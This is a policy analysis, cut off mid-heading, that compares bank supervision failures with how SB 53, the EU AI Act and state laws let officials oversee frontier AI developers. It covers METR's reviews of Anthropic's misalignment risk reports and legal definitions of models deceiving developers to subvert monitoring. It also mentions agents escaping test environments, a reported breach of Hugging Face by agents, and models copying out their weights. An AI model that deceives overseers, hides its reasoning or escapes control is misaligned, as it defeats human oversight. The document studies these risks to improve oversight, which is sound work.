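Even at Northern Rock, the FSA's supervisors followed its procedures in some of the decisions that mattered most, though they broke normal practice by failing to keep records of key meetings. The FSA allowed three years between full reviews and did not require developed financial analysis. A team that followed these rules perfectly could still have sent the panel papers that hardly examined how the bank funded itself.

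So the FSA's approach was flawed, but it is less clear that regulating by principles was the problem. The Turner Review attributes the FSA's old methods to the beliefs that markets generally correct themselves and that a firm's managers can judge its risks better than a regulator can. A regulator with a detailed rulebook could hold both beliefs. The FSA had assigned many of its most skilled staff to Basel II, a detailed international standard on bank capital, and Turner thought this had drawn attention away from liquidity. The FSA had also assumed that the Bank of England would never let a bank run out of cash.

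The rules for building societies provide a better argument against principles. They did not allow the kind of reliance on wholesale funding that Northern Rock had, but they stopped applying to Northern Rock when it became a bank. A fixed limit would have restrained it even if the FSA had never visited. But rule-makers have to know in advance what to limit, and uncertainty about what to require is one of the main reasons for using principles.

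Sants conceded that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". That is true, but it makes the problem sound mainly like one of bad character. Northern Rock's directors may have believed in their business model, and a supervisor would still have had to find out that they were wrong.

On balance, careless supervision explains much of what happened at Northern Rock, and the FSA's reluctance to question managers' strategies contributed to its failures at all three banks. Using principles made both faults more harmful, because supervisors who misjudged a bank had no firm limit to fall back on for some important risks, such as wholesale funding.

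Mervyn King, then governor of the Bank of England, doubted that the FSA would have acted even if it had understood the risks. He said a regulator who tried to restrain the banks before 2007 would have faced years of record profits, intense lobbying and demands to prove that the risks would end in disaster, which it could not have done. Turner added that politicians had wanted lighter supervision. The Treasury Committee found this account plausible but rejected it as an excuse, because the FSA was independent by law and did not need politicians' permission to do its job.

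### Thirty-one open findings at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology companies and their investors, and it grew quickly. The Federal Reserve, which supervised it, published a review of the failure on 28 April 2023. Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, led the review, which covered 2017 to 8 March 2023, just before the bank closed.

Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*. A finding is a formal notice of a problem, and it stays open until supervisors accept that the bank has dealt with it. The Fed began preparing an enforcement action in August 2022 but had not finished it when the bank failed in March 2023, according to *Key Takeaways From Regulatory Review of Bank Failures*.

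The Fed had more than six months' warning at Silicon Valley Bank, counting only from the end of August 2022, while supervisors at Northern Rock had about five weeks. The Fed also had formal powers and had decided to start using them. Barr concluded that supervision had lacked "sufficient force and urgency".

The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable Silicon Valley Bank had become as it grew larger and more complex, and that they had done too little about the weaknesses they did identify. A count of findings is a poor measure of how serious they are, and examiners can record 31 problems without seeing which ones could destroy the bank. Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) later recommended guidance telling supervisors of large banks to assess future risks as well as the relevant financial indicators.

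Barr's review partly blamed a policy change that had lowered standards and made supervision less effective. *Key Takeaways* links the delays to a shift in culture under Barr's predecessor, Randal Quarles. This explanation deserves some caution, since the Fed was investigating itself and Barr's review was faulting his predecessor's policy. *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, by the bank regulation blogger bankregblog, calls these conclusions the most interesting in the review but also the most nebulous.

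The Fed had also applied looser capital and liquidity requirements to Silicon Valley Bank than to the very largest banks. In its review, the Fed said stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient, according to Reg Report's *Bank's board, EGRRCPA, supervision lapses played key roles in failure of SVB* (2023).

At Signature Bank in New York, which failed the same month, a different group of examiners was also slow to issue its reports and could not get senior managers to fix problems the examiners had already identified.

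Silicon Valley Bank shows that early information does not guarantee prevention. The argument that early information is necessary rests less on Northern Rock, where better supervision might not have prevented the failure, than on how principles work. A firm may follow a principle without anyone watching, but if it misjudges what the principle requires, a supervisor must learn of the mistake in time to correct it before it causes harm. The same applies to AI developers under SB 53 and the AI Act. A supervisor that receives an early report still needs people who can recognise a serious problem and the power to make the company fix it quickly.

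Bank regulators have had far longer than AI regulators to settle how supervisors should turn findings into remedies, and they still have not done so. Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, observes that people broadly agreed that supervision had failed but disagreed about what to do. The US banking agencies have announced some changes in practice, but he thinks they have yet to state even a moderately clear principle to guide their supervision.

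## What developers' own safety frameworks and risk reports tell a supervisor

Supervisors of AI developers start from documents that the developers write, whereas the Federal Reserve's examiners wrote their own 31 findings on Silicon Valley Bank. SB 53 requires a published safety framework, a transparency report for each new frontier model, and confidential summaries of the risks from models a company uses internally. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a framework and a Model Report on the risks of a particular model.

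| Document | When it is due | Who can read it | What the developer may leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 safety framework | Always on the company's website; reviewed at least yearly; material changes published within 30 days, with reasons | Anyone | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law |
| SB 53 transparency report | On or before the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Anyone | The same |
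| SB 53 internal-use summary | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Cal OES staff with a specific need to know | No redaction rule, but the developer decides what goes into the summary |
| EU framework | Within five business days of the company finalising it | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Nothing from the AI Office's copy |
| EU Model Report | By the time the model goes on the EU market | The AI Office; the public may get a summary | Only what national security law requires the company to withhold |

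### California's three documents

A large developer's framework must describe how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews both before releasing the model or using it extensively in-house. The framework must also explain how the developer manages the risk that a model used inside the company will get around the company's oversight. The Act sets no danger threshold. A company can change its own thresholds, and a supervisor may not learn of this until a month later.

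A smaller frontier developer's transparency report mostly describes the product, giving the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and other steps they took under their framework. They can put all this in a system card, the technical document that AI companies already publish with a new model. Because the Act requires only summaries, a company can report that its tests found little danger without giving enough detail for an official to judge the tests.

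The internal-use summary is the only one of the three that routinely covers models a company has not released. According to the text that Kodama and Chen quote, a large developer must send Cal OES a summary of any assessments it makes of catastrophic risks from using its frontier models internally. If a company finishes a worrying assessment the day after it sends a summary, officials may wait three months for the next one. If assessments were finished evenly through the year, the average wait would be about six weeks.

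The Act requires Cal OES to limit access to these summaries and exempts them from California's public records law. It also requires Cal OES to review developers' incident reports and lets it share those reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but neither provision mentions the internal-use summaries. So a few officials at an emergency-management agency could receive an alarming summary without any express duty to review it or authority to share it. They may well do both anyway, but the Attorney General, who alone can sue, is not guaranteed to see it.

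SB 53's ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk should also cover blog posts and voluntary reports, because it is not limited to the required documents. Large developers must also not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The penalty clause, which Kodama and Chen also reproduce, covers false statements, missing documents and breaches of the framework, but only by large developers. A smaller frontier developer that misled the public would therefore break the Act without facing this penalty. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's revenue in the previous year.

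### What the AI Office receives

The Code of Practice specifies in more detail what a framework must contain. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached. That forecast, which has no comparable requirement in California, could give the AI Office months of warning.

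In the Model Report, a company describes the model's architecture and capabilities, explains why it considers the risks acceptable, and states the conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. It documents how it identified, tested and reduced the risks, and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so an official can read some of the raw test material. The company must update the report if it has reason to think its explanation no longer holds, and at least every six months for its most capable models.

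The company can release the model without the AI Office's approval. The Code also lets it deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version and the AI Office accepts that it is acting in good faith. In both California and Europe, the supervisor may therefore receive the main document about a new model on the day the public starts using it, which leaves almost no warning if the model causes harm in its first week.

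European law is less direct about false statements. The AI Act allows fines for breaching a provider's duties and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a formal request. A Model Report sent under a voluntary code is not such a reply, so if one were false, the Commission would probably have to either treat it as evidence that the company had failed to assess and mitigate its risks, or formally request the information and see whether the company repeated the false statement.

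The public gets less from the European system than the AI Office does. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only to the extent necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. In California, the state gets little more than the public does. A developer that redacts a document must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of material it removed and why. It must keep the original for five years but does not have to send it to the state.

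### How a duty to disclose can reward a thin assessment

SB 53 requires large developers to disclose the assessments they carry out, but it doesn't set a minimum for how many tests they run or how difficult those tests must be. As a result, a company that tests less will usually have fewer bad results to disclose.

Suppose a model has a dangerous flaw, and each test independently has a 20% chance of exposing it. A company that runs ten tests has an 89% chance of finding the flaw, and one that runs two has a 36% chance. The more careful company is therefore much more likely to report an alarming result, while the less careful one can usually publish a clean report without making any false statements.

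This also affects how much a supervisor can learn from a clean report. If half of all models have such a flaw, the chance that a model has it despite a clean result is about 10% with ten tests and 39% with two. An official who sees only a summary saying that testing found no serious danger may be unable to tell which figure applies.

Companies have other reasons to test thoroughly. They want to avoid disasters, and many of their customers ask about safety. A large developer also cannot quietly drop a test it promised in its framework, though it can avoid this constraint by promising little.

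*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a complaint from Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic was the first company to supplement its older safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a weaker "frontier compliance framework" that has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility and pointed out that Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of SB 53 than the one that passed.

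Companies need flexibility because tests of frontier models go out of date quickly, and they should be able to replace those tests without breaking the law. Still, Calvin's complaint reveals a weakness in SB 53. The Act requires the framework to cover internal use, but a company can apparently comply by describing its approach in terms that commit it to very little. Even a company without bad motives might keep its more ambitious commitments in a separate policy, where breaking them carries no penalty under SB 53.

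The Code of Practice reduces the problem by setting some minimum requirements for the assessment itself. Signatories must consider four named risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Kodama and Chen list what evaluation teams are supposed to have, including enough staff and computing power, versions of the model with few safeguards where these exist, and a recommended minimum of 20 business days before release. Signatories must usually also bring in outside evaluators for a new model. Much depends on how the AI Office interprets words like "adequate", but a company that ran two quick tests would struggle to claim it had followed the Code.

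### METR's review of the misalignment argument

Someone has to read the private version of a document to find out how much the public version leaves out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has done this several times for Anthropic. METR's review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is the most useful case for a supervisor. The 186-page report, which Anthropic published in August, covers its models from February to July. Anthropic produces these reports under its own policy, and they contain much more than SB 53 requires.

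This part deals with misalignment in high-stakes settings, where a model might act on aims its developers did not intend. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from this as low, up from very low in its previous report. It argued that its models were unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", roughly the ability to do harm without being caught, and very unlikely to be severely misaligned across the board without the company knowing. It also argued that if something did go wrong, monitoring and other safeguards had some chance of preventing a catastrophe.

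Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their only private evidence was the internal version of the report, and they called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments but did not change its conclusions.

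The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' still limited capabilities, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

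An official who had read only the public version could have agreed with METR that the risk was low while overestimating the monitoring. If the risk is low mainly because models are not yet capable of catastrophic harm, safety will depend more on monitoring as they improve, and that mistake would become more serious. Anthropic acknowledged part of this problem, listing among the limitations of its argument that its models' covert capabilities might be stronger than it believed or might change suddenly as models grew.

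The review covers one company and reflects the judgement of three people, so it cannot show how much public reports leave out in general. Anthropic also let outsiders read the private version and publish their criticism. Companies that refuse such reviews may leave out more, though outsiders cannot easily tell.

Examples are likely to be left out under SB 53 too, because a company that only has to publish a summary will usually cut them first. The random samples in a European Model Report should help, but they come from tests of the model, so they would not necessarily show how well a company monitors the models its staff use. METR found the public evidence about that monitoring misleading.

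The number of redactions is a poor guide to how much they matter. For an earlier review in March 2026, METR (2026) received a version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 that included five passages missing from the public version. A reader who knew only the number of missing passages could not have judged whether they were minor technical details or the main evidence of a problem.

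### Unreleased models and redacted evidence

METR had far more access for a second project, which examined how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. The company let METR interview staff and gave it data on training, benchmark scores for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one. METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research, with some uncertainty.

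Readers cannot check much of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its rivals move faster. That is a sensible reason to keep the evidence from competitors, and SB 53's exception for trade secrets would probably cover much of it, but the reason is much weaker for a supervisor, who could read the evidence in confidence.

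Including unreleased models also raised the estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares estimates of how much faster the company's models were improving than before. The estimate was about 1.7 times in an already published system card, and about 1.9 times once the newest internal models were included. Someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that there had been one large jump and otherwise no change in pace, but the internal models made that hard to believe. A supervisor who relied on SB 53's transparency reports would have seen only the public models.

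The extra access also mattered for assessing Anthropic's models against the company's own danger thresholds. METR drew on the same private data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had updated that threshold since its previous report.

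A supervisor enforcing a framework would often need to know whether a model had crossed a threshold, because that can determine which safeguards the company must apply. In this case the company set the threshold, revised it and judged whether its models had reached it. Evaluators with extensive private data could say only that a crossing was plausible, and they published this on 5 November, 113 days after the date in question. An official with only the public report would have had little basis for challenging the company.

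### Holding a company to its word

The main argument for publication is that outsiders can hold a company to what it publishes. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its own safety policy risked mostly embarrassment. Now the Attorney General can sue a large developer for departing from its published framework, and anyone who reads the framework can point out a breach.

Outsiders read these documents closely. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version in response. Calvin's complaint about the compliance framework likewise depended on being able to compare the framework with the company's older policy. Outsiders could not check the FSA's letters to HBOS in this way, because the letters stayed between the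 regulator and the bank. A small team at Cal OES could benefit a great deal from this free expert criticism.

Publication can also reveal problems that no one had asked about. Anthropic's August report described AI agents that had worked without monitoring or restrictions and had access to sensitive resources. The company also disclosed that it had directly trained on misaligned behaviour during a production training run, and that the process that graded models during training had access to their written reasoning. Such grading can teach a model to hide its intentions, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits these reports with revealing alarming information that Anthropic had no obligation to disclose.

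But a company that volunteers this much detail may decide to disclose less next time. A 186-page report gives critics far more material than a ten-page one, and it contains many more statements that someone could later call misleading. SB 53's exemption for honest and reasonable mistakes limits the legal risk but doesn't prevent bad publicity.

It can also be hard to show that a statement about AI risk is false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies do not make "structured, standardized claims about risk and safety" that others can cleanly verify. For example, they report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has just taught a model to do well on those tests. An Attorney General with access to a company's records could prove that it had skipped a test it promised to run. It would be much harder to prove that the company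 had misled the public by calling a risk "low", especially when independent evaluators had accepted the rating but doubted the reasons for it.

Part of the problem is format, which regulators could improve. The FSA's returns had serious gaps, but banks at least reported figures that supervisors could compare. SB 53 does not require developers to use the same tests, define their thresholds the same way or report results in a common format. If it did, an official could notice that one company had tested for a danger much less thoroughly than its competitors, even without knowing whether its conclusion was right.

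In August, Anthropic disclosed another problem that better forms would not have revealed. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary for cybersecurity readers, the company had found an eleven-month gap involving a classifier, an automated filter used as a safeguard. It retroactively raised its risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though to no higher than low. Any earlier assurance that overlooked the gap could have been honest, and SB 53 would have protected it if it was also reasonable. Until Anthropic noticed the gap, neither a published framework nor a confidential summary could have alerted a supervisor to it.

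## When an AI incident must be reported under California and EU law

Incident reports let supervisors learn of failures that a developer did not foresee in its framework and risk reports. California and the EU both require them, but mostly only after harm has occurred. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in a safeguard. Neither law required it to file an incident report about the gap unless the gap led to actual harm.

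### Four categories, three of which require harm

The official text of the California law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Theft of a frontier model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that make up the model), or unauthorized access or changes to them, if someone dies or is injured as a result.
2. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized.
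3. Loss of control of a frontier model, if it kills or injures someone.
4. A frontier model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of a very dangerous model, the developer would have no duty to tell Cal OES until someone was hurt. Even then, the developer would first have to find out that the thieves had used its model.

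The second category has the highest threshold. Read naturally, it requires harm on roughly the scale of a catastrophic risk, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in property damage. Officials would probably learn of harm that large without a report.

The bill covered more incidents in July 2025, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It included any unauthorized access to a model's weights, even if no one was hurt, any loss of control that damaged property, and deception of the developer, whether or not it showed a greater catastrophic risk. By September legislators had narrowed some categories to events that "actually result in harm", which the committee lists among the concessions to the bill's opponents. The Act's whistleblower provisions still use a slightly wider definition, in which the theft of weights also counts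 if it damages property.

### Deceiving the developer

Only the fourth category can apply before anyone is hurt, so most of the early warning Cal OES could get from incident reports depends on it, but its definition is hard to meet.

The model has to use "deceptive techniques", which the Act does not define. An AI agent that deletes the record of its own actions has plausibly deceived its developer, but one that exploits a flaw in its test environment and does not try to hide it may just have used every available means to finish its task. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the Act to the breach of the AI platform Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 and concluded that the law arguably did not require a report. They point out that deception is notoriously hard to define, especially if it depends on an agent's intentions.

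The model must also deceive its own developer, with the effect or aim of subverting that developer's controls or monitoring. A model that hid its actions from a hospital or bank using it, without interfering with the developer's systems, would fall outside this category however dangerous its behaviour was.

The exemption for evaluations covers only those designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. Developers build such tests deliberately, and Cal OES would learn little from a report on each one. But if a model deceives its developer during a test of its hacking skills, the developer probably cannot rely on the exemption, because that test was not designed to elicit deception.

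Finally, the deception has to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Act sets no baseline for measuring the increase, which could be the previous model or the company's latest risk assessment. Someone also has to link a single act of deception to a possible disaster that kills more than 50 people. Arnold and Llerena think this element is the hardest to satisfy. They object that a company often cannot know whether an incident reveals a greater risk until someone has investigated it, and that "the purpose of incident reporting is to produce that information".

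An event qualifies only if it meets all these conditions. Suppose a company's lawyers see four disputed conditions, give each an 80% chance of being met, and treat them as independent. The chance that all four are met is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. The lawyers could honestly conclude that the event probably does not qualify, even though they think it probably meets each condition.

### Fifteen days, or 24 hours

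SB 53's 15-day period for reporting to Cal OES starts when the developer discovers the incident. The Act does not specify whether discovery occurs when staff first notice the event or when the company decides that it meets the definition. On the second reading, a company could spend two months analysing whether a model's behaviour amounted to deception and still report on time.

Business groups complained that the 15-day deadline was inflexible because a company might not know all the facts by then. This objection seems weak because a developer can file an amended report when it learns more.

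If a developer discovers that such an incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. That authority may well be the police rather than Cal OES, and the Assembly committee's analysis indicates that the developer must still report to Cal OES within the usual 15 days.

The Act's 24-hour reporting duty applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents. The theft of model weights does not count until it injures someone, so the theft alone would not start the 24-hour period, even if the developer knew that the thieves were about to use its model in an attack.

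So in the first three categories, the report always comes after the harm that triggers it. It can still help prevent further harm if the incident is continuing or other companies have the same weakness.

### Four items and a portal

Cal OES's reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model. A developer can provide this in a few paragraphs.

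Arnold and Llerena list what an official would want to know about an event like the Hugging Face breach: how hard it was for the agents to escape their test environment, how long the company took to notice, whether anything similar had happened before, and whether any of the harm is still going on. A report can include the four required items without answering any of these questions.

Cal OES's web page on the law, *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, links to a secure portal where developers and members of the public can report incidents confidentially. Developers can also use it to submit their summaries of risks from internal use. Public reports give Cal OES a source of information independent of the developer, but the form includes a question about why the incident qualifies, even for members of the public, and a user who sees a model misbehave will rarely know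 whether it deceived its developer.

California's public records law does not cover these reports, so most people will learn about them only from the anonymized annual summary that Cal OES sends to the legislature and the governor. If the first summary, due from 1 January 2027, lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether there were no reportable incidents or companies did not report them.

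Cal OES might eventually receive fewer reports than one would expect from the Act. It may designate a federal reporting rule that developers can follow instead of California's, even if the federal rule doesn't require them to report anything to the state.

The Act's penalty for large developers also applies if they fail to report an incident. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but do not face the penalty.

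### Faster deadlines in New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois copied California's four categories but gave companies much less time to report. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, allows 72 hours. According to the law firm DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), that period starts when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore cannot safely delay a report by putting off its determination.

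Reports in New York go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which has long enforced cybersecurity rules. Under the sharing provisions reproduced by the insurance publisher IRMI, the office must consider passing reports to the state's attorney general, and a developer that follows a federal rule instead of New York's must send the state a copy of each report. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The first annual report is due in 2028.

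Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in January 2027. According to Illinois Senate Democrats, companies must report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 hours in urgent cases. In the version that the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), the 72 hours start when the company has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. Illinois also requires independent audits (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026), and auditors might find incidents that a company misjudged.

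A shorter deadline helps only with events that must be reported. If a company decides that a theft of model weights has injured nobody, it does not have to report the theft in any of the three states, whether the deadline is 15 days or 72 hours.

### The European definition

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to a person's death or serious harm to their health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

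Under EU law, a single death can be a serious incident even if the AI system caused it only indirectly. If a doctor relied on an AI system's wrong diagnosis and the patient died, the death could qualify. In California, it would not be a critical safety incident unless, for example, the developer had lost control of the model.

The European definition has no equivalent of California's deception category. If a model deceived its developer and caused no harm, the developer would not have a serious incident to report, though it might have to update its Model Report under the Code of Practice.

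Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for its signatories to report, and the shortest is for damage to infrastructure.

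| Law or code | Event | Deadline for first report | When the period starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days | Discovery |
| New York | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Determination, or facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Illinois | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | Facts supporting a reasonable belief (Senate version) |
| All three states | Critical safety incident with imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Discovery |
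| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | Awareness that the model was involved |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days | The same |
| EU Code | Death | 10 days | The same |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days | The same |

The five-day deadline also covers a model that copies its own weights out of the company's systems. The AI Act's definition does not list cybersecurity breaches separately, so it is unclear whether a company must report a breach that has caused no other harm. The Code's wording suggests that signatories should report it. Stolen weights would then become reportable much earlier in Europe than in California.

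Signatories must report if they suspect "with reasonable likelihood" that their model caused the harm. They must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the chain of events, the victims, the company's response, the root cause and related patterns from the company's monitoring, which can include near misses. In November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, which should make incidents at different companies easier to compare.

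The Code also expects signatories to look for incidents, for example in police and media reports, and to make it easy for users and other businesses to report them. California has no such requirement. EU law still requires a company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, to report incidents without undue delay, but the Code's deadlines do not bind it.

Article 73 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities, generally within 15 days. The deadlines are shorter for incidents involving deaths or infrastructure disruption. The EU has postponed the high-risk rules from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

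### Harm done, risk revealed and near misses

Lawmakers have three main ways to design the trigger for a company's report. A harm-done trigger applies once someone has been hurt or something damaged. A risk-revealed trigger applies when an event shows that a danger is greater than people thought. A near-miss trigger applies when an event could have caused harm but luck or a last safeguard prevented it.

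Suppose an AI agent escapes from its test environment and gains control of a water utility's pumps, but an engineer happens to notice and shuts the agent down before it changes anything. A harm-done trigger would not apply. Under a risk-revealed trigger, the developer could argue that the escape revealed little about the model because the test environment was unusually weak. The developer would have less room to argue under a near-miss trigger, because the agent came close to causing harm regardless of what the escape revealed about the model.

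Reporting based on near misses can also leave out some risks. Anthropic's classifier gap plausibly revealed a risk, but it was not clearly a near miss unless someone had tried to exploit the gap.

New York's 2025 bill originally required reports of several kinds of event that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the law firm Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). These included theft of model weights, a model acting autonomously without a user's request, and the critical failure of technical or administrative controls. Amendments in March 2026 replaced this list with California's four categories. UK banks had a broader duty under SUP 15, which covered serious matters that might occur in the foreseeable future.

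Arnold and Llerena favour a rule closer to New York's first version. They want companies to report what is most likely to change officials' understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and security failures. Companies would have to report theft of model weights and loss of control even if nobody was harmed.

### How aviation collects near misses

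The history of the US Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), the best-known system for collecting near misses, shows what regulators may not learn if only incidents that have caused harm must be reported. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

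The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but many pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which cannot punish pilots, has collected the reports instead. Its analysts remove names and other identifying details, look for hazards and send out alerts.

FAA rules forbid the agency from using an ASRS report to punish the person who filed it, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days can still usually avoid a fine or suspension. The violation must be unintentional, and the pilot must not have committed another in the previous five years. NASA stamps the part of the form that carries the reporter's name and returns it as proof of filing.

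NASA has received more than two million reports, and recently about 100,000 a year. These reports can reveal that a hazard exists, which is what TWA's pilots needed to know in 1974. But because people choose whether to report, the number of reports doesn't measure how common a hazard is.

An equivalent for AI would have to offer companies something other than immunity. Pilots value immunity because a suspension can end a career, but a large AI developer risks a penalty of at most $1 million under SB 53 and probably worries more about publicity, lawsuits and its competitors. Anonymity would also be harder to provide, because there are only a handful of frontier developers. NASA can hide one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but a detailed account of an escaped agent might identify the developer even without a name.

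Individual engineers are more like pilots in this respect. Cal OES's portal accepts confidential reports from the public, but it comes with no promise like the FAA's to waive penalties, and the annual summary is a poor substitute for NASA's alerts.

### How much goes unreported

Under all these systems, those who must report incidents decide whether an event qualifies. Medicine provides the best evidence on how often such people fail to report, because researchers can compare the reports with patients' records.

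*Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in these studies used more intensive methods to find harmful side effects of drugs, then checked how many had reached the voluntary reporting systems that regulators relied on. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

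That range makes it hard for a regulator to estimate how many cases have occurred from the reports it receives. Ten reports would mean about 56 cases if 82% go unreported, but 500 if 98% do.

Even serious side effects usually went unreported. In some studies of general practice, the median rate of under-reporting was 95% for all side effects and 80% for more serious ones. In several hospital studies, it stayed at 95% for serious cases.

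Lopez-Gonzalez, Herdeiro and Figueiras (2009) later reviewed 45 studies of why health professionals did not report drug reactions. The most common reason, found in 95% of the studies, was the belief that only severe reactions needed reporting. Many professionals also worried about looking foolish if they reported only a suspicion, or thought it nearly impossible to establish that a drug was responsible.

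Unclear definitions seem to cause much of the underreporting, even inside a single institution. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' own incident systems had captured only about 14% of the harm to Medicare patients in their care. In roughly six in ten of the harmful events, staff had not thought they had to report what happened.

These findings may exaggerate the problem for AI. Doctors are busy, many of them report voluntarily, and they rarely face a penalty for not reporting, whereas a frontier developer has lawyers and a legal duty to report. Makers of medical devices are a closer comparison, since US law generally gives them 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions. Everhart and colleagues (2025) examined more than four million manufacturer reports and found that about 71% had arrived within 30 days and about 9% after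 more than six months. Most of the rest lacked usable dates. That is much better than the doctors' record, but the study covered only events that manufacturers eventually reported, so it cannot show how many went unreported.

AI developers also have a stronger motive than doctors to decide that an event does not need to be reported, because their own product is at fault. SB 53's fourth category gives them several plausible grounds for doing so. The rate of under-reporting for AI incidents is unknown, and measuring it would require comparing companies' reports with their internal records.

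### The case for narrow triggers

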